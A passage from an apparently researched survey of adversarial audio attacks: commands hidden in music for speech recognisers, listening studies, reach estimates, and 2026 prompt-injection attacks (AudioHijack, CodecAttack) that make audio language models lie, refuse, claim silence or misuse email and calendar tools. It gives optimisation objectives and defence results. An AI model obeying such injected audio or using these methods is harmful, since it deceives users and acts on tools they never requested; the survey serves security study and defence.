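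*SoundSignaling* (2018) is a more suitable comparison. It describes a system that delivers information by modifying music from a person's own collection, so the listener has to notice the changes. The evaluation examined whether people who know a track or genre are more likely to notice a change, and whether this still holds while they are busy with another mental task. The same design would suit studies of hidden commands, since people often play music while doing something else.

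For the over-the-air songs, 40% of participants thought the noise came from the loudspeaker or sounded like a radio, and only 2.2% thought it came from the song itself. A listener who blames bad reception has little reason to suspect an attack. These answers and the few reports of different words leave more than a fifth of the participants unaccounted for. Some of them may have answered "not sure", in which case the 65% includes people who were not sure they heard anything wrong.

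### The Devil's Whisper survey

Chen and colleagues received 120 questionnaires and kept 70. Their survey ended with a clearly spoken number for participants to write down, and they discarded questionnaires that appeared to contain random answers. The remaining participants judged altered songs made for Google Assistant, Google Home, Microsoft Cortana and the Amazon Echo.

Only 17.5% of participants thought the altered songs were normal music, while 66.4% heard noise and 16.1% thought somebody was talking. The Echo songs did best, with 25.7% considering them normal. The songs therefore hid the content of the command much better than the fact that something was wrong.

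Nobody recognised more than half of a command on first hearing, and only 1.4% of people did after a second. Chen and colleagues chose the 50% threshold because they assumed that hearing half the words would be enough to attract attention, but fewer might do. Someone who caught only "Okay Google" in "Okay Google, navigate to my home" would have understood two of the six words and would fall below the threshold, though that phrase alone could make a phone owner suspicious.

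For comparison, the participants also heard songs with a plain synthetic voice mixed in. Of these listeners, 42.9% recognised more than half of the command on first hearing and 64.7% on the second. The mixes were ones that triggered the devices about as often as the altered songs, usually because the voice was much louder. The survey therefore shows that optimisation makes a command harder to understand at a similar success rate, but it does not show whether this is true when the perturbations are the same size.

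The exception is "take a picture", where both recordings had nearly the same SNR. Even so, 60% of the participants could identify the spoken command, while none could identify the optimised one. The form of the perturbation must therefore matter as well as its strength.

The percentages for both kinds of recording fit a group of 70, so the same people probably heard both. If so, a participant might have heard a command clearly in one clip and then heard it again in the altered version of the same song. That would make the low recognition rate more convincing. But hearing obvious voices in other clips could also have made people more suspicious, raising the share who reported noise or talking. The researchers also asked whether each recording was a weird song, and they reported no results for unaltered songs.

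### How knowing the command changes what people hear

Priming means that earlier information affects how somebody perceives what comes next. Listeners use their expectations to fill in unclear speech, so someone expecting the word "light" can hear it in a vague syllable. Devil's Whisper warns that the commands in its samples become easier to understand once listeners know what they are, and recommends playing the samples to people who don't know about the research.

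A demonstration with the hidden command in its title is a poor test of whether a stranger would notice the command, because listeners already know what to listen for. Researchers who judge their own altered songs have the same problem.

Priming could also work against an attacker. If an assistant announces that it has turned off the light, everyone in the room learns what the command was, and they might hear it more easily if the song repeats it. The second hearing in the Devil's Whisper survey did not test this, because nobody revealed the command between hearings. Researchers could measure the effect by revealing the command after the first set of questions and playing the song again.

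Practice has a weaker effect. Qin and colleagues gave each participant 20 listening tasks and found that people distinguished altered recordings from originals about 3% better in the second half than in the first. A person who hears one altered song at home doesn't get this practice.

### Why SNR is a poor guide to audibility

SNR ignores both masking and what a perturbation sounds like. One that resembles a voice can be much more noticeable than an equally powerful one that blends into the drums. Chen and colleagues found that SNR mostly matched their listeners' answers, but warn that it becomes less accurate when the distortion fits into background noise.

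Judging by the two surveys, SNR alone may reveal little about what listeners notice. CommanderSong's over-the-air songs had an SNR of less than 2 dB, and 65% of listeners found them abnormal. Devil's Whisper songs made for the same commands as the survey's mixes had SNRs of about 6 to 14 dB, so the perturbation was much smaller, but 82.5% of listeners noticed something. Differences in the surveys' questions and clips could explain some or all of this reversal.

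Schönherr and colleagues tested strict and relaxed versions of their method. When it kept strictly to the calculated hearing threshold, the successful recordings had an average SNR of 19.38 dB. When it could exceed the threshold by up to 20 dB, the average SNR was better, at 21.76 dB. But the strict version did better on their measure of audible noise, where lower is better, scoring 2.02 dB on music samples compared with 3.39 dB for the relaxed version. Listeners also rated the strict version slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant.

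Segmental SNR, which is calculated for short segments and then averaged, partly accounts for how a recording changes over time. *Dompteur* (2021), which presents a defence for speech recognisers, uses this measure but calls it only a rough approximation of perceived quality, so the researchers also ran a listening test.

The largest comparison with music comes from Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*. They altered ten-second clips from 1,000 tracks in six ways, for example by adding noise or changing the pitch, speed or dynamic range, to produce 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips. Two hundred volunteers, 50 of them with a background in music, listened on their own headphones in quiet surroundings and rated how similar the clips in each pair sounded.

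The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with these ratings, where 1 means the clips fall in the same order and 0 means no relationship. In a second test, volunteers heard two altered versions of a clip and chose the one closer to the original. SNR's correlation with their choices was 0.26. A measure that uses a neural network trained on music reached 0.44, and the researchers' own model, trained to match human hearing better, reached 0.65.

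These figures probably understate how well SNR works for hidden commands. Speeding up a song slightly means its samples no longer line up with those of the original. Subtracting one from the other leaves a large difference and gives an SNR of around −3 dB, even if most listeners would barely notice the change. A song with a hidden command keeps its original pitch and speed, so SNR should work better for it. None of the 18,000 pairs contained a hidden command, so the study can't show how much better.

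### Keeping the perturbation below the hearing threshold

A better measure has to account for masking. Even in silence, a sound must reach a certain level before people can hear it, and this threshold depends on its frequency. Masking occurs when a louder sound raises the threshold at nearby frequencies. MP3 compression uses this effect to discard parts of a recording that people are unlikely to miss. An attacker can put the perturbation into those parts.

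Schönherr and colleagues took their thresholds from the MP3 model. They divided the carrier into short time windows and frequency bands and calculated the threshold H for each combination. With S for the spectrum of the original and M for that of the altered recording, the aim is to keep the difference within the threshold at every time t and frequency k:

*D(t,k) ≤ H(t,k), where D(t,k) = 20 log₁₀ (|S(t,k) − M(t,k)| / max|S|).*

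Dividing by the loudest point in the original puts the difference on the same decibel scale as the threshold. During gradient descent, the method scales each change by how far the difference is below the threshold. It makes smaller changes where a listener would soon hear them and stops adding to the difference where it already exceeds the threshold.

Qin and colleagues use a penalty instead. They first find a small perturbation that produces the right text, then refine it by minimising:

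*ℓ = ℓ_net + α · average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0).*

Here ℓ_net measures how far the recogniser is from producing the command, p(k) is the level of the perturbation at frequency k, and θ(k) is the masking threshold of the original recording. Any part of the perturbation below the threshold adds nothing to the penalty, however much power it contains. The weight α sets how much inaudibility counts, and the program raises it when the attack works and lowers it when the attack keeps failing.

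The results of their listening study depended on what participants were asked. The researchers recruited 80 online workers and told them to use headphones. When participants heard one speech recording at a time, they reported noise in 23% of the altered recordings and 19% of the originals, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they heard both versions and had to choose the more natural one, they picked the original 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They described an original and its altered version as identical in 76% of cases, and two copies of the same original as identical in 85%.

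People rarely noticed anything in a single recording, but they could detect some of the changes when they had the original for comparison. A listener at home normally doesn't have the original to hand. Someone who has heard the song dozens of times remembers how it should sound, however, and may notice more than a person who doesn't know the song, but less than one who can compare the two versions directly.

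These recordings also failed completely when the researchers simulated playback in a room. A version designed to withstand echo worked in about half of the simulations, but listeners found 83% of its recordings noisy, compared with 6% of the originals. This background rate had been 19% in the earlier session. Qin and colleagues suggest that the obvious noise in the other clips made the originals seem cleaner. A background rate from one study can therefore be misleading in another, so the 19% used above to judge the CommanderSong results is only a rough guide.

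Masking should largely survive playback because echo changes the song and the perturbation in about the same way at each frequency. But a robust perturbation has to be larger, and the masking threshold limits how large it can be before listeners hear it. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* reports a similar trade-off. Including masking in the calculation improved the results with listeners but made the recogniser get more words wrong.

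### Listening tests with music

Most of these listening tests used speech as the carrier, but Schönherr and colleagues also included three clips each of music and birdsong. Thirty people listened through headphones in a soundproofed room and rated each version from 0 to 100 against the original. The researchers hid an unaltered copy among the versions and included one made without hearing thresholds as an example of poor quality. They excluded three participants whose ratings showed they could not reliably recognise these reference recordings.

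Versions that used the hearing thresholds scored significantly better than those that did not, but listeners who compared them directly with the original usually still rated the original higher. The altered versions often scored about as well as the original in only one of the nine comparisons, which used birdsong rather than music as the carrier.

The same study tested understanding separately, with speech recordings. When participants transcribed the original words, their word error rate was 12.61% with the perturbation and 12.59% without it. None understood the hidden text. None of the 22 participants was a native English speaker, so native speakers might have caught more. Both tests used audio files directly, without playing them through a room.

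Other researchers have altered music to mislead software that analyses songs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAIA*, attacked systems that recognise cover versions or musical genres. They removed the passages that most influenced the software and had a neural network compose replacements. On a five-point scale, listeners gave these songs 4.0 and 3.8 for the two tasks when the attacker knew the software's internals, and 3.6 and 3.3 when the attacker did not. Methods that add noise instead scored between 2.5 and 3.4.

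A rewritten passage may therefore sound better than one with something added to it. However, these attacks only had to cause a wrong classification, while a hidden command needs specific sounds in order. A rewritten passage might leave too little freedom to produce them.

*MAIA* also describes an attack by Duan and colleagues (2022), who used regression on listeners' ratings to model how strongly people perceive a change in music. They then searched for alterations that deceived the software while keeping the predicted difference small. This method targets audibility more directly than SNR does, but according to *MAIA*, it depends on subjective ratings and may not work equally well for other music or listeners. To use it for hidden commands, researchers would first need ratings of songs that contain them.

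### What a sound listening test needs

A convincing test would include unaltered versions of the same songs, played through the same loudspeaker. Otherwise, people might attribute equipment noise to the perturbation. Each participant should hear only one version of a song and should not know that the study concerns voice commands. The researchers could first ask participants to describe the clip, then ask whether it contained speech, and finally ask what the words were. Starting with a question about hidden words would draw attention to them.

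A listening test should resemble an actual attack, with the loudspeaker near the voice assistant and the listener elsewhere in the room. Headphones make quiet details easier to hear, while echo and background noise may cover them. The test should also use the versions of the song that trigger the assistant in that room. Listeners who miss a quiet perturbation made only for audio files fed directly to the recognizer may still notice one that works over the air.

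Participants need to hear the whole altered passage, and the software could check this by recording how long each clip plays. One group would listen attentively, to show what people can notice, and a second would listen while reading or cooking, to show what people are likely to notice in everyday life. Both groups should say whether they know the song.

A study would need about 1,600 independent answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 23% in reports of noise. Qin and colleagues divided 80 participants among three experiments of 20 tasks each, which gives only about 530 answers per experiment if the groups were equal, so their non-significant result does not rule out a small audible difference. A command hidden in a popular song would have to go unnoticed by far more people than any of these studies tested, and one person who understands it can warn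 everyone else.

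## How far music could spread a hidden command

Yuan and colleagues developed CommanderSong partly to affect many victims automatically and from a distance, instead of playing a recording near each of them.

Researchers argue that songs with hidden commands could affect millions of users, because radio stations, video sites and streaming services deliver the same recording to many listeners. These listeners often have a phone or smart speaker nearby, so one altered song could give the same command to a very large number of devices.

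Each step is plausible, but the hidden command can succeed only if the song plays through a loudspeaker near a device that is listening, and that device runs a speech recogniser that the song works on.

### Listeners and listening devices

The potential audience is large. *Global Music Report 2026* (2026), from the global record industry body IFPI, counts 837 million users of paid streaming accounts. *Spotify supera 788 milioni di utenti e raggiunge 306 milioni di Premium* (2026), published by TecnoAndroid, reports that Spotify alone had 788 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2026, of whom 306 million paid. The two totals overlap, and Spotify's includes people who come for podcasts. Neither total separates people listening on loudspeakers from those using headphones, and headphones would keep a hidden command from reaching other devices in the room.

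The number of assistants in use is harder to establish. Storyboard18's *97% Amazon devices compatible with Alexa+ as company pushes AI assistant adoption* (2026) reports that Amazon has sold more than 600 million Alexa devices, but that includes devices people have since thrown away or unplugged. The same article mentions only "tens of millions" of regular users. In the CommanderSong survey, 70.6% of participants used a voice-controlled device (including smartphones) every day, but they were online workers in 2018 and may have used such technology more than most people.

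Music often plays in the same room as a voice assistant. At a press event in October 2026, Amazon said that customers in Japan had played more than 520 million hours of music through Echo devices in a year, according to *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026). But music played through the assistant's own speaker is probably the least useful to an attacker. To pick up its owner's voice over the music, a smart speaker normally subtracts what it is playing from the microphone signal, which would presumably remove much of an altered song. The attack is more likely to work when the music comes from a separate loudspeaker, such as a television or a radio.

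A phone may be less protected against commands from its own loudspeaker. Yuan and colleagues mention research by Diao and colleagues (2014) in which an Android app without any permissions could control the phone by playing spoken commands.

Assistants can also do more than they could in 2018. Alexa+ can place orders and book restaurants, and Amazon says customers complete three times as many purchases with it as with the older Alexa, according to Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing*. A successful command could therefore be more valuable to an attacker, but these added abilities don't affect how many devices would act on it.

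### The iFLYTEK, YouTube and radio trials

Yuan and colleagues tested whether songs made for Kaldi also worked on two products from iFLYTEK, which they say had 70% of the Chinese speech recognition market. They submitted the songs as files to iFLYREC, an online transcription service, and played them through a loudspeaker to iFLYTEK Input, a voice-typing app running on four phone models.

| Command | iFLYREC, file | iFLYTEK Input, over the air |
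|---|---|---|
| Open the door | 100% | 100% |
| Good night | 100% | 100% |
| Airplane mode on | 66% | 0% |

The paper does not report how many attempts these percentages cover. If they are word success rates, like the others in the paper, 66% could mean that iFLYREC got two of the three words in "airplane mode on" right every time but never transcribed the whole command. None of the three commands includes a wake word, which an attack on an assistant would normally need.

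For the YouTube trial, the researchers repeated a five-second clip containing "open the door" four times to make a video of about 20 seconds. They played the sound through a desktop loudspeaker, and iFLYTEK Input recognised the command on a phone up to half a metre away, so the command had survived YouTube's compression. Carlini and Wagner had needed a much larger perturbation to survive MP3 compression. The CommanderSong clip may have survived because the researchers had already made it robust to random noise. One clip on YouTube in 2018 is little evidence of whether hidden commands would survive the compression that streaming services use in 2026.

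In the radio trial, which used a small FM transmitter, iFLYTEK Input recognised "open the door" on all three phone models. FM radio can carry a command hidden in a song because the command uses the same frequencies as speech. It could not carry an ultrasonic command, since it transmits sound only up to about 15 kHz.

Both trials used one of the two commands that had already worked perfectly on iFLYTEK, so they don't show how well a less reliable command would spread. The researchers also had to switch on voice typing beforehand, and the app only displayed the words without carrying out the command. In everyday use, the attack would probably just insert an odd phrase into a message someone was writing.

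This also weakens the paper's case for mass impact, which cites the user numbers of apps that used iFLYTEK's voice input. The messaging app WeChat alone had 963 million users. The command could have affected only people who were dictating near a loudspeaker when it played, probably a tiny fraction of that number.

The small transmitter covers only a limited area, which is part of the problem that songs were supposed to solve. To reach a whole city, an attacker would have to either persuade a radio station to play the song or override its signal. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers took over an FM channel, and imagine a driver who listens to that channel while using a phone for navigation. A hidden "Okay Google, navigate to my home" could then change the route, which they consider a serious danger to the driver and passengers.

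That song worked on Google Assistant in 18 of 30 plays in October 2019, but only at close range in a meeting room. The researchers report no test in a car, where there is engine and road noise and the phone may be further from the loudspeakers.

### Broadcasts that triggered assistants with ordinary speech

Broadcasts have triggered voice assistants in people's homes, but with speech that everyone could hear. In January 2017, a television presenter in San Diego was discussing a girl who had ordered a dollhouse through Alexa. He repeated a phrase like "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse", and some viewers reported that their own Echo speakers then tried to order one.

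That April, Burger King did the same thing deliberately. An actor in a television advertisement said "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?", and nearby Google Home speakers began reading out the Wikipedia article on the Whopper. Within hours, Google stopped the speakers from responding to the advertisement, but Burger King then broadcast a new version that triggered them again.

These incidents support the argument about distribution. A single broadcast can reach assistants in many homes, and the assistants did not distinguish a voice on television from their owner's. However, the reports were largely anecdotal and can't be used to estimate what share of the devices within earshot responded.

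They are also weak evidence that a hidden command would work equally well. In Chen and colleagues' July 2019 comparison, plain synthetic speech worked every time, while the altered songs made for the same commands worked in only 46 of 80 plays. Ordinary speech also works on any assistant that uses the same wake word, whereas an altered song may fail on a different recogniser. People are less likely to notice a hidden command, but Google's quick response suggests that this advantage may not last long once a company learns of the broadcast.

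### A rough estimate of reach

A simple formula helps to show which of these conditions matters most:

*devices triggered = N × r × v × s.*

Here N is the number of listeners, and r is the share who have a suitable device close enough to the loudspeaker. Of those devices, v is the share running a speech recogniser that the song can trigger. The last factor, s, is the chance that such a device carries out the hidden command at least once.

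An attacker can increase s by repeating the command. If one play succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent plays all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

*s = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.*

Songs made for Google Assistant in 2019 succeeded in 4 to 19 of 30 plays, depending on the command. If each play is independent, the chance of at least one success in five plays is 51% for the weakest songs and 99% for the strongest.

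These are upper estimates, because plays in the same room are not independent. Suppose the weakest song works every time in 13% of rooms and never in the others. Its average success rate would still be about 4 in 30, but repetition would not help, and s would stay at 13%. For the strongest song, s would stay at 63%. The true values probably lie between these figures and those from the formula.

There are no published figures for r or v, so any estimate depends on assumptions. Suppose that 5% of listeners have a device in range (r) and that the song works on the recogniser in 10% of those devices (v). If each play succeeds 40% of the time, the average for Google Assistant, the chance that at least one of five plays succeeds (s) is 92%. In an audience of ten million, the song would then trigger about 46,000 devices, or one for every 217 listeners. The table varies one factor at a time and keeps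 the other two at these middle values.

| Factor | Low | High | Devices triggered, low to high | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device in range (r) | 1% | 20% | 9,200 to 184,000 | 20 |
| Recogniser on which the song works (v) | 1% | 50% | 4,600 to 231,000 | 50 |
| Success in five plays (s) | 51% | 99% | 26,000 to 50,000 | 1.9 |

The song would trigger about 500 devices with all three factors at their low values and nearly a million with all three at their high values. The success rate per play, which researchers tried to improve in most of the experiments, accounts for little of this difference.

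The share of devices with a vulnerable recogniser, v, has the greatest effect under these assumptions, and test results support giving it a wide range. NI-Occam's song for "turn off the light" worked on assistants from five companies, which suggests that v could be high. But CommanderSong's recordings failed on all four commercial assistants that Chen and colleagues tried in 2019, so v can also be zero.

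Unlike the other two factors, this one can change everywhere at once with a single update. The seven songs that worked on Siri in January 2019 had stopped working by July. When v is zero, the command fails however often the song is played and however many people hear it. A song may take months to become popular, which gives the company plenty of time to update its recogniser.

Amazon's customers are already divided between two assistants, the original Alexa and Alexa+. If 97% of the devices Amazon has sold can run Alexa+, roughly 18 million can't, though many of those are probably no longer in use. Some devices that can run Alexa+ still use the original. It is unclear whether the two versions recognise speech in the same way. If they don't, a song made to trigger one may not trigger the other.

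An attacker could try to raise v by fitting one song to several recognisers. Yuan and colleagues found that none of the CommanderSong recordings they tried worked on DeepSpeech. They then altered ten of the recordings further with Carlini and Wagner's method until DeepSpeech transcribed the commands, and Kaldi still recognised them. However, they fed the audio files directly to the recognisers and knew the internals of both. An attacker rarely knows the internals of a commercial product.

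The range r might matter even more than the table suggests. The 2019 tests on commercial assistants reached two metres at most, so a television across the living room would often be too far away. People who own a voice-controlled device don't necessarily have it that close to the music.

A large audience also makes discovery more likely. In the Devil's Whisper survey, 1.4% of participants understood a command on second hearing. At that rate, 140,000 of ten million people who heard a song twice would understand the command, about three times the number of triggered devices in the middle estimate. The survey had only 70 participants, who were listening for anything odd, so the true share could be much lower. But the triggered devices would also attract attention, because assistants often answer aloud or do something visible.

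### Evidence of real use

Kingsley (2026) writes in *Hey Siri, Are You Listening to the Music or Taking Orders?* that nobody is hiding commands such as "open the door" in songs to produce a physical effect. Kingsley does not explain the basis for this claim, and one writer's statement can't rule out cases that nobody reported. Kingsley does, however, dispute a similar claim by the researchers who controlled voice assistants with a laser in 2020, who said they had seen no sign of malicious use.

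According to Kingsley, the documented use of hidden sound on the public is for advertising. In March 2016, US Federal Trade Commission staff sent warning letters to 12 developers whose Android apps appeared to contain code from the company SilverPush. The code could use a phone's microphone to detect inaudible signals from a television and record what the phone's owner was watching. SilverPush said American television programmes did not contain the signals at the time.

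A year later, Arp and colleagues identified 234 Android apps that listened for such signals, and found the signals in 4 of 35 shops in two European cities. This shows that companies were willing to hide signals in sound played in public. But these signals, at 18 to 20 kHz, were meant for apps designed to detect them. They did not have to fool a speech recogniser, which is the difficult part of hiding a command in music.

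IFPI complains of fraudsters who collect royalties by generating artificial plays for fake or manipulated recordings. They evidently manage to get such recordings onto streaming services, but the artificial plays don't expose real listeners to the music. Someone spreading a hidden command would need people to choose the song and play it aloud, which is much harder to arrange.

Many of the commands researchers have tested also offer a criminal no obvious way to profit. "Open the door" is useful to a burglar only if he is outside the right house when the song plays. A command to call an expensive phone number or order a product could make money from strangers anywhere, but the payments would leave a trail, and the same unexpected request might appear in the assistant's history in thousands of homes.

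A small attack would be harder to detect. If one speaker turned off a light during a song, its owner would probably assume it had mistaken the lyrics for a command. The lack of known cases is therefore better evidence against a successful mass attack than against occasional attempts on individual homes.

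## Attacks on audio language models in 2026

Up to 2024, researchers attacked recognisers that only turned sound into text. An audio language model takes in sound, often with typed text, and produces its own answer. An attacker can therefore aim for a particular answer instead of a transcript.

In older voice chat systems, a recogniser transcribed the user's speech, a language model answered in text, and a third program read the answer aloud. Newer models process the sound directly, either as acoustic features or as codes from a fixed vocabulary of short sounds. Developers can also connect them to tools for tasks such as searching the web, downloading files or sending emails. To use a tool, the model writes a short line in a set format and the surrounding software carries out the request, so anyone who controls what the model writes can control the tools.

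In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) name the voice modes of ChatGPT and Gemini as consumer products that run on audio language models. But a company can still put a separate speech recogniser in front of a language model, so Google's switch from Assistant to Gemini doesn't by itself show how a Gemini speaker processes a song playing in the room.

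### AudioHijack: choosing the model's answer

A group led by Meng Chen of Zhejiang University developed the AudioHijack attack and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. Meng Chen is not the Chen of the Devil's Whisper paper.

In their scenario, a user gives an assistant a recording and asks a question about it, such as what piece of music it is. The attacker has altered the recording beforehand but can't see or change the user's request. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in material that a model processes for another person. Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated this with sound in 2023, but only on two models and with perturbations that people could hear.

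AudioHijack doesn't hide spoken words in the recording. It makes the model begin its answer with a sentence of the attacker's choice, such as an announcement that it will now search for something. The model then tends to treat this sentence as the user's wish and acts on it. With x for the original recording, x̂ for the altered one, M for the model, c for the user's request and r for the chosen answer, the task is roughly:

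*minimise the average over c of L(M(x̂, c), r), while keeping x̂ close to x.*

L measures how far the model is from giving the answer r. Averaging over requests distinguishes this attack from those on recognisers, where the sound was the only input. In this attack, the same recording has to work with requests the attacker has never seen, so the researchers optimised it over 100 sample requests and tested it on 100 others.

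The attack also tries to keep the model's attention on the recording. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the next word. In failed attempts, the user's request had drawn attention away from the recording, so the optimisation penalises any version of the recording that receives too little. On one model, recordings made for a single request worked with only 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the goal, while those made with many requests worked more than 77% of the time.

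### The reported success rates

Meng Chen and colleagues attacked 13 open models with six kinds of goal. Five of these involved only the model's answer, making it claim that the recording was empty or inaudible, refuse the request, state a falsehood, pass on a malicious link, or adopt a strange persona. The average success rates for these five ranged from 84% to 94% over 13,000 attempts. Three other language models judged whether each answer showed the intended behaviour.

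The sixth goal was tool misuse, which the researchers tested on the three models that support tools. They provided tools for searching the web, downloading a file, listing calendar entries and sending an email. The paper's headline range of 79% to 96% comes from these three models, although the abstract gives it for all 13. The average was highest for a web search and lowest for listing calendar entries and then emailing them to the attacker. Mistral's Voxtral Mini completed that sequence only 59% of the time, often because it asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

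SpeechGPT was much harder to attack than the other 12 models, with success rates of 15% to 42%. It represents all sound with only 1,000 codes, while two other models of the same type have more than 16,300. The researchers suggest that so few codes leave little room for fine adjustments.

The claim that the signal works whatever the user says is therefore roughly true for most of these models. Success fell slightly when requests were longer than about 100 tokens (words or parts of words), and it varied more with spoken requests than with typed ones.

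In AI Nexus Daily's *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026), Meng Chen says preparing a signal takes half an hour. This matches the paper's shortest time, 32 minutes for a one-minute recording, which the researchers measured on the smallest of the 13 models using two powerful graphics processors. A three-minute recording, about the length of a pop song, took 61 minutes.

In those tests, they altered only 15 seconds of each recording to try to make the model claim that it heard nothing. This worked 97% of the time with one-minute recordings, 85% with three-minute ones and 58% with ten-minute ones. Altering 30 seconds of a ten-minute recording raised the rate to 89%. All the recordings came from company earnings calls, so the results show how length affects attacks on speech and might differ for songs of the same length.

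### What AudioHijack showed for music

The main experiments used carriers picked at random from a collection of speech, everyday sounds and music. The paper doesn't report separate success rates for the three types, or whether any of the recordings that triggered tools were music.

Only the test of sound quality, which used five carriers of each type and five models, gives separate results for music. Music had the highest average SNR, at 30.1 dB, compared with 29.3 dB for speech and 28.6 dB for other sounds. AudioHijack reshapes the carrier with short artificial echoes instead of just adding a perturbation, so the result resembles a recording made in a room. The researchers call music an ideal carrier because its existing reverberation conceals the change.

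An SNR of 30 dB means that the perturbation has about 3% of the music's amplitude, much less than in any of the over-the-air attacks on recognisers. But the researchers calculated this SNR against a version of the original with echo added, so the echo doesn't count as a change. For comparison, they made altered music without echo, which reached 27.2 dB against the untouched original. The version with echo would probably have a lower SNR than that if it were also measured against the untouched original.

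The researchers didn't run a listening test, although the paper's title calls the injection imperceptible, and someone who knows the music might notice the added echo. The perturbation is also within the normal range of hearing. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy alarmują. Niesłyszalne polecenia mogą manipulować sztuczną inteligencją* describes malicious frequencies that the human ear can't register, which would be true of an ultrasonic attack but not of this one.

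Meng Chen and colleagues gave the recordings to the models as data, without playing them through a loudspeaker, and optimised them without simulating playback in a room. They tested no smart speakers or phones. Futurism, a technology news site, however, described a song or film playing in the background and taking over a smart speaker, and Infobae mentioned podcasts, YouTube videos and calls. Their results support the concern about uploaded files and online meetings, where a model receives the sound digitally, but provide no evidence about a song on the radio.

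### The Microsoft and Mistral services

The researchers needed access to a model's internals to prepare a recording, so they couldn't attack ChatGPT or Gemini in the same way. They chose commercial services closely related to open models. They made recordings for Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini on their own computers, selected 50 successful attempts for each goal, and sent these to Microsoft's and Mistral's services. Voxtral Small, a harder target, uses the same component to process sound as Voxtral Mini but has a different, larger language model.

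| Goal | Microsoft, Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral, Voxtral Mini | Mistral, Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that the audio is empty or inaudible | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| State a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Pass on a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopt a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The table includes only attempts that had already worked on the local model, so its rates overstate how often an untested recording would work. The local success rate for tools was about 85% on both smaller models. Multiplying this by the table's rate for tools suggests that roughly half of all such recordings would work on the corresponding service.

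The tool requests also had limited consequences, because the researchers defined the tools themselves and used placeholder web and email addresses. The test didn't involve a customer's calendar or a real malicious file. It does show that a service can produce a valid tool request that its user never made.

In a reply printed by Futurism, Microsoft welcomed the work but pointed out that the study tested "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It said that developers often build models into applications and can use its tools to add further layers of protection. Mistral did not respond to a request for comment from *IEEE Spectrum*, which had reported on the research.

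Microsoft is right that an application could block some of these actions, for instance by asking the user before it sends an email. Voxtral Mini's requests for confirmation had a similar effect. But Microsoft doesn't dispute the results in its reply, and some developers won't add such protection to their applications. The protection would also do little against a false answer, since there is no action to block.

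### Defences against AudioHijack

Meng Chen and colleagues first warned Voxtral Mini about hidden instructions and gave it examples of normal and manipulated answers. This reduced the attack's success by less than seven percentage points, except for refusals and malicious links, where it fell further. The figure applies only to this warning, although Infobae and Rzeczpospolita give about 7% as the effect of current defences in general.

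Next, they asked the model to check whether its answer matched the user's request. It identified only 28% of the manipulated answers and wrongly flagged 4% of normal ones. It recognised openly malicious behaviour more reliably than false claims that the audio was empty, because such claims look like ordinary responses to the request.

Another method hid part of the sound from the model and measured how much the probabilities of its next words changed. Even with the best setting, it would have missed 21% of the altered recordings if tuned to give false alarms on 21% of normal ones. WaveGuard, an older defence that distorts the sound and looks for a change in the output, did little better than guessing.

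Inspecting the model's attention worked best. Altered recordings drew attention away from the user's request in a recognisable pattern, and a simple classifier detected 93% of them. Of the recordings it flagged, 98% were altered. When the attacker steered attention less strongly, detection fell to 69%, while the attack's success rate dropped by no more than ten percentage points.

Even the better result could mean too many false alarms for a large service. If half of the test recordings were altered, the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.9% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmless recordings would get about 19,000 false alarms, probably far more than the number of real attacks. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so a developer who only sends requests to a company's model would have to rely on the company to run it.

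### Why compression removes small perturbations

Recordings sent over the internet usually pass through a codec, a program that compresses sound and restores it at the other end. Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues note in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) that messaging apps convert voice notes to Opus and streaming services convert uploads to AAC or MP3. All three formats are lossy, so the restored sound isn't identical to the original.

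A lossy codec saves space by storing details less precisely where people are unlikely to hear the difference. For example, if it rounds the strength of one frequency to the nearest ten, a value of 100 in the original song and 103 in the altered song both become 100, and the perturbation disappears. At low bit rates (the amount of data per second), the codec also discards many high frequencies.

Attackers who hide a perturbation by masking, as Schönherr and colleagues did, put it where an MP3 encoder can round most coarsely, so compression is more likely to damage it. Researchers had therefore proposed compression as a defence, but larger perturbations survive it more easily, as the CommanderSong clip did on YouTube in 2018.

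Roh and colleagues tried to make an attack that survives audio compression. Their method, CodecAttack, uses EnCodec, a neural-network codec, to convert a recording into a compact numerical description. The attacker alters this description and converts it back into sound. During optimisation, the program also compresses the result with Opus at varying bit rates, to find a perturbation that withstands this compression.

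The resulting perturbation has 88% of its energy below 4 kHz, where codecs store sound most precisely, compared with 70% when the researchers altered the sound wave directly. They compared the two methods using banking requests in ordinary speech, with perturbations of similar size. After Opus compression at 64 kilobits per second, CodecAttack worked for 80% of recordings and the direct method for 24%.

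The researchers attribute this gap to compression, but the direct method did no better at higher bit rates. It still succeeded only 26% of the time at 192 kilobits per second, where Opus changes the sound very little, so it may have been a weaker attack from the start. Leaving out the Opus step provides stronger evidence for their explanation. Without that step, CodecAttack worked for all 40 music clips when they were uncompressed but for none at 32 kilobits per second or below, compared with up to 60% when the step was included.

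### Music that gets a false verdict

The music experiment targets a hypothetical streaming service rather than a voice assistant. The service uses an audio language model to check uploaded tracks. In one task, the uploader wants the model to call a clip "human-produced", which would let AI-generated music through a filter. In the other, the uploader wants it to report no copyright match. The tasks used 40 and 45 clips of about 25 seconds each, including jazz, classical and calm music.

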